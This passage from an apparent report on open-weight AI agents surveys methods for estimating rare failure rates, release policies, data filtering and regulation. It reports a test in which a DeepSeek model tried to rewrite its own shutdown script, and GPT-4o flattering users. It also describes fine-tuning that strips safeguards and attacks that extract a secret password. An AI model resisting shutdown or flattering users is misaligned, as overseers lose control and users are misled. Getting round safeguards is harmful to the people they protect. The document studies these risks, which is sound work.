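This matters for agents because their harms usually come from a series of tool calls rather than one predictable sentence. A tester would have to repeat whole runs or use a more efficient method for estimating a tiny probability for a single prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats such methods and forecasting as complementary, with forecasting better suited to predicting when failures will appear at scale.

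Angell and colleagues have combined them. They estimated the risk for 30% of a set of 7,725 requests, then used those estimates to forecast the chance that the worst of the remaining 70% would exceed various risk thresholds. The forecasts were reliable, although the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

Repetition also matters, because an agent that wakes every half hour sends much the same prompt each time. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses up to about 100 samples per prompt to predict how many prompts will succeed at least once in up to 1,000 attempts. That number depends on how success rates vary across prompts, which differs between models. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the success rates of 159 harmful prompts followed a similar pattern at the low end for several leading models, but not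 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Large deployments can also require extrapolating further than Anthropic's experiments did. A million agents doing 50 runs a day would process up to 50 million inputs daily, nearly five orders of magnitude more than a test of 1,000, while the experiments covered at most three. Anthropic expects the method to extend smoothly, since billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Whether it does depends on the shape of the tail beyond the measured points.

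### Three sources of error

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out mathematically that the errors come from noise, curvature and missing kinds of input.

The forecast is noisy because the method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as roughly the one-in-1,000 level. In a particular test, it might be the one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 level. These errors tilt the line, and a small tilt greatly changes forecasts far from the data. In the worked example, if the measurement for the top 0.1% had been 10^-3.5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for one input in a million would be 20%. With 10^-4.5, it would be 1.3%.

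Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. With ten points placed in the usual way, it makes the forecast too high on average. For a perfectly straight tail, a test of 44 inputs would on average give a forecast for the worst of 891 inputs that would be right for the worst of about 2,400. This may partly explain why Anthropic's forecasts were too low only a third of the time. Placing the points differently removes the bias but not the random variation.

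If the tail is curved, a straight-line forecast will be too low when the scores climb faster than the line and too high when they level off. Extreme value theory doesn't rule out this curvature. For example, the maximum of many draws from a normal distribution approaches the Gumbel type, but the normal distribution's tail is curved, and the curve may still matter in a test of ordinary size.

The third error is the most serious for a large population. Suppose a fraction ε of inputs are of a dangerous kind. The chance that a test of m inputs contains none of them while a deployment of n inputs contains at least one is about e^(−mε)(1 − e^(−nε)). With 1,000 test inputs, a million deployment inputs and one dangerous input in 100,000, this chance is 99%. If each dangerous input causes a failure half the time, the ten or so in the deployment will cause about five failures, on top of the 1.3 in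 the worked example. The fitted line doesn't account for these failures because the test contained no dangerous inputs. When a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare failures from common inputs alone.

These forecasts assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. In one of their experiments, when the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 squared orders of magnitude.

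### What happened on real prompts

The requests in Anthropic's misuse experiment all came from one AI-generated source, which may make a tail unusually smooth. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on 85,601 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, all marked as toxic in the public collection WildChat. The behaviour they forecast was a mild one, starting a reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

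For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-case probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were no more or less accurate for larger models than for small ones. These figures come from tests of only 44 prompts, fewer than Anthropic ever used.

Using more test prompts didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate. For a similar measure on the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployment always ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, close to correct with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. With 5,000 test prompts, forecasts were too high for most other quantities the researchers tried, including how toxic a message is and how long a reply is. A tester who sees only the test set therefore can't assume that the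 error is on the safe side or correct it by adding a standard margin.

### Training a model to be forecastable

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its forecast is from the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that error. Then they split the inputs again and repeat.

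This training can backfire when used alone, because a model that fails all the time is easy to forecast. In one trial, the forecast became much more accurate while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a score.

In the first of two main experiments, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Tests had 44 prompts and deployments had 891, including about three specially optimised attacks that the test usually lacked. Training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut it by a factor of less than 6. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of almost 60 before training and less than 2 afterwards. The chance of the worst prompt succeeding fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with ordinary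 safety training.

In the second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. The squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from simply training the agent to perform well. A standard correction to the forecasts afterwards raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

Real prompts were harder to train on. The first models trained on the toxic WildChat prompts ended up producing mostly asterisks instead of usable replies. A gentler version of the training, which limits how far the scores can move, left the model answering normally and cut the squared error about threefold, which reduces the typical error by a factor of 1.8.

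To use the remedy, whoever trains the model needs access to the weights and a risk score that they can compute for thousands of inputs. They also need training sets that are as large as the deployments they want to forecast and already contain the rare dangerous kinds of input. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on new inputs of kinds that the training had covered, so it offers no assurance about an attack that nobody has thought of. It is worth the effort mainly for a developer who will make many forecasts from small tests later.

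The trainer must also check that the model hasn't moved its failures to outputs the score doesn't measure. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, often later in the reply, and the trained model leaked it in none.

The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. For open agents, the developer of every popular model would have to repeat the work for each harm and each new version. An owner who then fine-tunes an open-weight model could change the shape of the tail again, and the developer's forecast would no longer apply to that copy.

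## Measuring very small failure probabilities directly

Forecasting the worst inputs starts with a failure probability for each test input, which is hard to measure for an agent by running it repeatedly. Measuring a probability of 10^-5 to within 10% takes about 10 million runs, which *SCARCE* (2026) calls infeasible for conversations of several turns.

Importance sampling can avoid this problem. The tester samples from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrects for how much more likely each failure was in the copy than in the original.

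### How the correction works

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x to a fixed prompt, and q(x) the probability that the copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. The original's failure probability is

P = Σ p(x) h(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

This is an average over the copy's replies in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x), called the reply's weight, instead of 1. The tester estimates it by drawing n replies from the copy, adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by n. The estimate is correct on average for any copy that can produce every failure the original can.

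Suppose the original fails in two ways, paying a fake invoice and forwarding a password, each with probability 5 × 10^-6, for a total of 10^-5. A copy makes each mistake 5% of the time, so every failure has a weight of 5 × 10^-6 / 0.05 = 10^-4. Among 1,000 replies from the copy, about 100 are failures, and the estimate is 100 × 10^-4 / 1,000 = 10^-5. Its typical error is about 9%. Direct sampling would need about 11 million runs for the same accuracy.

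Suppose a different copy pays the fake invoice 10% of the time but forwards a password only once in a million replies, one-fifth as often as the original. A sample of 1,000 replies will contain about 100 payments of the fake invoice, each with a weight of 5 × 10^-5, and almost certainly no forwarded passwords. The estimate is then 5 × 10^-6, half the true value, and nothing in the sample reveals the error. About one sample in a thousand does contain a forwarded password. That single reply has a weight of 5, so the estimate rises to 0.005, 500 times the true value.

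Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. The variance of the estimate, relative to P², is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is how often the copy fails, and χ² measures how differently the original and the copy divide their failures among the possible kinds. For the first copy, r is 0.1 and χ² is zero, so the bracket equals 9. For the second, r is practically the same but χ² is about 25,000, and the bracket is 250,000. The corresponding figure for sampling the original directly is 100,000. The second copy is therefore worse than no copy at all, although it fails in a tenth of its replies.

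Long runs make this harder, because a reply's weight is the product of one ratio for every token. If the copy's probabilities differ from the original's by about 10% per token, at random, the weights typically vary by a factor of 2 after 50 tokens and by a factor of more than 1,000 after 5,000. An agent can easily write 5,000 tokens in one run. (The replies from its tools don't add to the problem. A tool responds to a given request in the same way whichever model sent it, so those probabilities cancel.)

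### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues first checked how often supposedly safe models fail when someone repeats a request. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details, without trying to trick the models into complying. They compared each model's most likely answer to a request with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

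| Model | Requests whose most likely answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A short test can estimate the average failure rate accurately but miss many of the prompts that can cause failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) put 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with 5 answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

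If every prompt arrives once, population risk depends only on the average failure probability across prompts. But an agent that runs every half hour receives nearly the same prompt about 17,500 times a year, so a failure probability of 10^-4 per run gives it an 83% chance of failing at least once within the year.

The counts also depend on the model that Angell and colleagues used to judge which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests that get 10,000 harmless answers will have at least one flagged. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge had a lower false-alarm rate, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, no sampling method can measure a failure rate far below the false-alarm rate of whatever detects the failures. Broadwater and Broadwater's own judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers.

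Angell and colleagues then tried importance sampling. They used a tenth of the requests to choose one failure-prone copy of each model, and drew 1,000 answers per request from that copy. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 from 500 samples. It also worked for two milder faults, flattery and made-up facts. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

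The method can return much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4. But 10,000 direct samples can't confirm a probability far below 10^-4, so nobody knows whether that estimate is right. Yang and colleagues add that building such a copy requires examples of the failure, which are hard to collect when the failure is very rare.

### Extrapolating back from frequent failures

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, consider a developer who gives a model extra training to write more secure code and wants to know whether it helped. In their example, Qwen3-8B has to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through the code's running time. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. 2,000 runs typically contain no failures either before or after the extra training,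 so the developer can't tell the two versions apart. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had made failures rarer.

ALE places the models on a scale, with the version that had the extra training at −1 and the version without it at 0. Copies at higher settings are increasingly prone to failure. Over part of this scale, the logarithm of the failure rate follows roughly a straight line, so ALE measures the rate where failures are common and extrapolates along the line to estimate it where they are rare.

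ALE needs only one measured point to determine the straight line, rather than the usual two or more, because the tester can also calculate the slope at that point. The slope is exactly the average, over all failing replies, of how quickly the logarithm of each reply's probability changes along the scale. The tester must measure at a setting that comes before the line bends, and ALE chooses this setting using a scan of replies that don't need to be labeled as safe or unsafe.

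In the example, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at setting 4.5, or about 12%. Suppose the slope means that lowering the setting by 1 divides the failure rate by six (an invented figure). The rate at 0 is then 0.12/6^4.5, or about 4 × 10^-5, and the rate at −1 is about 6 × 10^-6.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three of the counts. The method measured rates of about 10^-5 using roughly 1,000 labelled runs, plus the unlabelled scan. All the tests used short pieces of code from one model with 8 billion parameters.

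The same 1,024 replies can also supply an importance-sampling estimate, which allows a clear test of what happens when a copy misses some kinds of failure. In one coding task, the copy's failures included none of the failing programs that the target model had written. The importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low, while the extrapolated one was only 31% too high. Some other extrapolated estimates were further off, including one that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high.

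The confidence intervals are more worrying for a safety guarantee. For the estimate that was 77 times too low, even the top of the 95% interval was 50 times below the directly measured rate. An interval calculated from the copy's replies can't account for kinds of failure missing from those replies. An auditor couldn't have known these failures were missing, because finding them takes the many direct runs the method is supposed to avoid. A large disagreement between the two estimates would at least be a warning.

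### Down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues have measured much rarer events using iterative unalignment, a method that repeatedly adjusts the copy so that it fails often but otherwise stays close to the original. They do this to try to keep both terms of the variance formula small.

Most of the events studied are harmless, such as a particular word appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens. They were chosen because their true probabilities are easy to calculate. The model's next-token probabilities show how likely the word was to appear, even in a text that doesn't contain it. This provided reliable reference values for probabilities as low as 10^-9. Estimating a probability that small with 10% precision by direct counting would take about 10^11 runs.

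For words with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in texts of 50 tokens, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Preparing each copy took another 38,400 samples, but the whole procedure still took over 800 times less computation than direct sampling.

Events with several parts were harder to measure. In texts of ten tokens, a single very rare word took about 350 samples, while three words in any order took 4,096, even though that combination was far more common than the single word. Harmful agent runs probably resemble the three-word case more closely, since an agent may have to find a password, open a message and send it before any harm occurs. The method also needs a measurable quantity that rises as the failure gets closer. The word's probability serves this purpose for a word,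 but someone has to devise such a quantity for an agent that deletes a database.

The two models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Without an altered copy

A tester can also break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one answer in ten passes a first threshold, and one in ten of those passes a second, then one in a hundred passes both. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies this idea to models that a tester can access only by sending prompts and reading replies.

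The researchers estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives answers of 6,000 tokens or more, which waste computing power. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept those that produced the longest tenth of the answers, all at least 492 tokens. They then generated variations on these prompts whose answers also met that minimum. Repeating this selection twice raised the minimum to 1,022 tokens and then to 2,243. In the final group, 23.3% of the answers reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.3 × 10^-4. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent random prompts would have produced fewer than one such answer on average.

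The method works because length varies by degree, which shows how close each run came to failing. An unauthorised payment either happens or doesn't, so the tester would need another way to tell which runs came close. The prompts were also artificial, assembled by a small language model from its own vocabulary. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. The paper therefore presents its figures as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in real use.

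Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do something similar within a single reply. They sample only the original model and regularly shift their sampling toward the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal state. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses sampling methods from statistical physics. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their word events, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5.

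### Reading the risk from a network's internals

All these methods require observed failures, or at least near misses. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the network instead. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once, and each is strongly active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^-40, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

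Everything depends on the independence assumption. If the 20 features always occurred together, the probability would be 1%.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the approach on language models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. One method records the model's internal state on a set of inputs, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand recorded states yield a million artificial ones. This method outperformed direct sampling, but importance sampling over inputs did better still.

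A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no examples of the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoids this, but it tends to overestimate because the two parts of a state aren't independent, though in a safety audit it is better to overestimate than to underestimate.

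In 2025 the Alignment Research Center narrowed its goal to beating random sampling, as *Competing with sampling* explains. It has now done so for one kind of simple network. In its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a calculation that uses about as much computing power as N samples sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates the kind of structure that the calculation ignores, and the center expects trained networks to be much more difficult.

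### From 10^-5 to a population

| Method | Access needed | Smallest rate checked or reported | Tried on multi-step agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | model weights | about 10^-4 | no, single replies |
| ALE | token probabilities of both versions | about 10^-5 | no, short code |
| Iterative unalignment | model weights | 10^-9 | no, up to 50 tokens |
| Black-box method | prompts and replies | 2 × 10^-4 | no, single replies |
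| Wu and Hilton | weights and internal states | 10^-9 | no, one token |

Most of these methods need full access to the model, so only the developer or someone it trusts can use them on a closed model. Any auditor can use them on an open-weight model, including versions that owners have modified. Open agents that run on open-weight models are therefore easier to examine with these methods than agents that depend on a hosted model.

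Importance sampling can in principle be extended to agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations that multiplies the weights from each turn and uses a simulated user. The tester would also need simulated mailboxes and bank accounts, because connecting a failure-prone copy to real ones would be unsafe.

Each estimate in the first three rows of the table applies to one prompt, so a tester would have to repeat the work across configurations. That might be feasible. At 1,000 runs each, testing 3,000 configurations would take 3 million runs, a hundredth of the 300 million failure-free runs required to certify a rate of 10^-8 by direct testing.

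But a rate of 10^-5 is nearly 2,800 times higher than the 3.6 × 10^-9 that the hypothetical guarantee on payments allows for a million agents. The only methods in the table that have reached rates that low did so for single words and other simple features of short texts.

Someone would also have to check that a method still works at that level on real agent tasks. Reichherzer and colleagues required at least five directly observed failures for each comparison. At a rate of 3.6 × 10^-9, observing five failures for a single configuration would take about 1.4 billion runs, or $14 million at one cent per run.

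## The case for acting on model weights before release

Nobody can yet measure failure rates near 10^-9 on real agent tasks, but a developer may be able to lower a failure rate without knowing it exactly. Everyone who runs a given open-weight model starts from the same weights. Advocates of acting on the weights before release argue that release is the last point at which one decision can affect every later copy, and that nobody can reverse a release.

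*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI hosted the model, so it was able to restore an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work and their owners could keep sharing them.

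Suppose a million agents run a model that fails once in a million runs. At 50 runs a day each, they cause 50 failures a day. If a provider hosts the model and fixes the fault after a week, the total is 350 failures. If the model is open-weight and half of the owners never install the fixed version, the total is about 9,300 in the first year.

Owners can also remove safeguards. Filters that check prompts and replies are separate programs, so anyone running the model can switch them off. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

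### Keeping the strongest models back

The simplest proposal is to withhold the most capable weights, permanently or for some months. Its effect depends on how far open models trail closed ones, because that gap determines how long a dangerous ability is available only through companies that can monitor its use.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, put the gap at 3 to 12 months in July 2026, depending on the ability. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, but they rely on estimates from 2024 and 2025, and the lower end may have fallen since then. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

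If one developer withholds a model, the people who would have used it will probably run the next-best open model instead. For deliberate misuse, the benefit of withholding is then the difference in how much harm the two models make possible. That difference might be very large if the withheld model could help someone design a weapon and the alternative couldn't.

Withholding a model could cause more accidents. Suppose 100,000 owners want to move to a new model with a failure rate of 10^-8 per run, but have to keep an older one that fails three times as often. At 50 runs a day each, there would be about 55 failures a year instead of 18. These rates are invented, and a more capable model might also do more damage when it fails. But a policy designed to stop weapons could easily leave the parent with the school emails using a model that is worse at reading dates.

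A delay also gives everyone else time to prepare. Security teams could fix software vulnerabilities before attackers can use the new model to find them, provided no other developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Comparing a model with what is already available

A model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, based a release policy on this comparison. It published a 12-page summary of the policy on 3 December 2026.

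The company would compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, with separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
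|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | standard assessment |
| L2 | at or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce risk, consideration of a phased release, and ethics committee approval |
| L3 | at or above the leading closed models | analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and ethics committee approval |

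DeepSeek would test every model intended for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. In a recent outside test, the research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. A test of the hosted service would therefore have shown less than a third of the rate for downloaded copies.

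The policy was no longer on DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The article relies on copies that readers saved. Whether the policy is in force is unclear.

Comparing a model with existing ones also has weaknesses, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If a careless developer publishes a very dangerous model, every slightly weaker model falls into L1, and its developer can publish it under standard procedures. A long series of releases that each add little risk could add a lot in total.

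The comparison also doesn't account for the number of copies. A model slightly weaker than the best open one would be in L1, but if it ran well on a cheap laptop, people might run ten times as many agents, causing about ten times as many failures. This omission matters less for weapons, where one capable user with one copy may be enough to cause serious harm.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can start with a hosted version or give the weights to a small group, then widen access if nothing goes wrong. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical options between hosted access and full release. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the owner's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can still cut off access. However, replies are slower, and users might reconstruct the missing part. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. A developer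 could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods for this can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than even a small language model has.

Staged access could supply some of the evidence that testing can't. If 100,000 agents each used a hosted preview for 50 runs a day, they would complete 300 million runs in 60 days, all in owners' own configurations. Supporting a failure rate below 10^-8 requires that many runs without a failure. The developer would have to run the preview without guardrails, find a way to detect failures on owners' computers, and hope that early users resemble later ones. Each of these is difficult, but the developer could at least stop the preview after a serious failure.

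Developers of popular open models have so far said little about these measures. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025. No developer mentioned staged deployment or training a model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harm. Six developers described, at least briefly, how they had selected training data for safety. Some developers may have taken precautions without describing them.

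### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A model can't easily provide information it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on the full dataset, and others on a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

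The filter had two stages. A program first checked documents against a list of technical terms and accepted the roughly 91% that contained too few of those terms to be flagged. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main collection.

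To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

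The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. Each step adjusts the weights after a small batch of text. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

This is impressive, but 10,000 steps takes little computing. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, or about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the real obstacle is finding good material to train on. The set they used contains 24,453 documents, and producing it and the matching test questions cost more than $200,000. A data set about real weapons might be much harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much harder, or how good it would have to be.

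The models were also small and not especially capable, and the test measured factual knowledge, not the ability to complete a dangerous project. Casper and colleagues say that the filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss had little effect, and they suspect that results depend heavily on the developer's filtering method.

Filtering has a more basic problem with agents. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well, and an agent with a web search tool is in much the same position. They point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model's help, but an agent that searches, reads and combines hundreds of papers could save that person a lot of work.

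Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. In earlier studies by other groups, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a willingness to be rude or help with a crime does not depend on any particular fact. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

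### Safeguards that resist modification

Another approach is to train the finished model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a dangerous ability. Several groups published methods for this in 2024, but most have proved weak. Their developers often reported resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers tried to break the safeguards, even the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

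O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods from that year. Circuit breaking adds small sets of weights to several layers of the model and trains them so that dangerous text should produce internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while harmless text should produce the same activity as before.

| Safeguard | Held up against | Failed against |
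|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the dangerous subject | the answer supplied in the prompt |
| Circuit breaking | the answer supplied in the prompt | fine-tuning, even on unrelated encyclopedia articles |
| Both together | each of these attacks used separately | fine-tuning combined with the answer in the prompt |

The researchers also added false biology documents to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. In many cases, these documents raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

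The comparison favours filtering, which Casper and Mindermann call the hardest current safeguard to remove after release. But a developer has to choose it before training begins, because removing knowledge from a trained model is still an unsolved problem. Filtering also can't change the many open-weight models people have already downloaded.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most detailed legal duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from only the first two duties.

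This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. So the law treats the most powerful open models much like closed ones. But it provides no way to recall a model after release, and developers have difficulty reporting incidents when they can't see what owners do.

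The Act also depends on there being someone to hold responsible. Hu and Rong note in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026) that the open-source exemption assumes an identifiable provider and doesn't address developers who use pseudonyms. Groups of volunteers have already trained models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters by pooling computers over the internet. For such a model, there may be no single company that decides whether to release it.

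California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not forbid the release of weights.

The strongest recent US federal action concerned hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could do this to an open-weight model, because the developer can't switch it off once the weights are released.

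In July the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of copying American research. Some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The technology industry objected in an open letter on 24 July, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed the letter, although both sell access to closed models, but Anthropic did not.

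Chinese policy probably matters more, since China dominates open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Chinese companies have begun to act on their own. Besides DeepSeek's policy, Alibaba and Tencent have announced plans to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, 观察者网 reports.

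### The case for openness

Critics of release restrictions argue that public weights make AI safer because independent researchers can examine the model without asking its developer for permission. Casper and colleagues point to the safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek-R1. Outsiders can also estimate the probability of rare failures themselves instead of trusting the developer's figures.

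Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run a model on its own computers to look for security holes without sending its code or patient records to another company. DeepSeek makes this argument in its policy, and adds that developers anywhere can build new safety tools on open models.

In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that defenders will always gain more than attackers. His example is a model that could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Preparing a defence could take years, even with an effort like the one that produced the Covid-19 vaccines. The balance between attackers and defenders may therefore differ between fields. Software flaws are quicker to fix than gaps in a population's immunity, although many software owners never install the fixes.

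Dependence on a few providers is a risk in itself. In June, for example, an export directive cut off customers around the world from two models at once, a decision they had no part in. It would not have affected anyone running a downloaded model. The stakes are higher for political activists, and Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) presents open weights as essential to resisting authoritarian governments.

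Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from rules that made open ones harder to release. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that this could amount to regulatory capture, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the safety concerns are wrong. Casper, O'Brien and many of their co-authors work at universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes, and they also praise the benefits of open models.

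The most practical objection is that a restriction in one country leaves foreign releases untouched. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, owners could still download Kimi or DeepSeek. A ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect people who obey the law. Amodei accepts this point, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes the remark that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". (The policy writer Dean Ball goes further and argues that a ban on open models would fail.)

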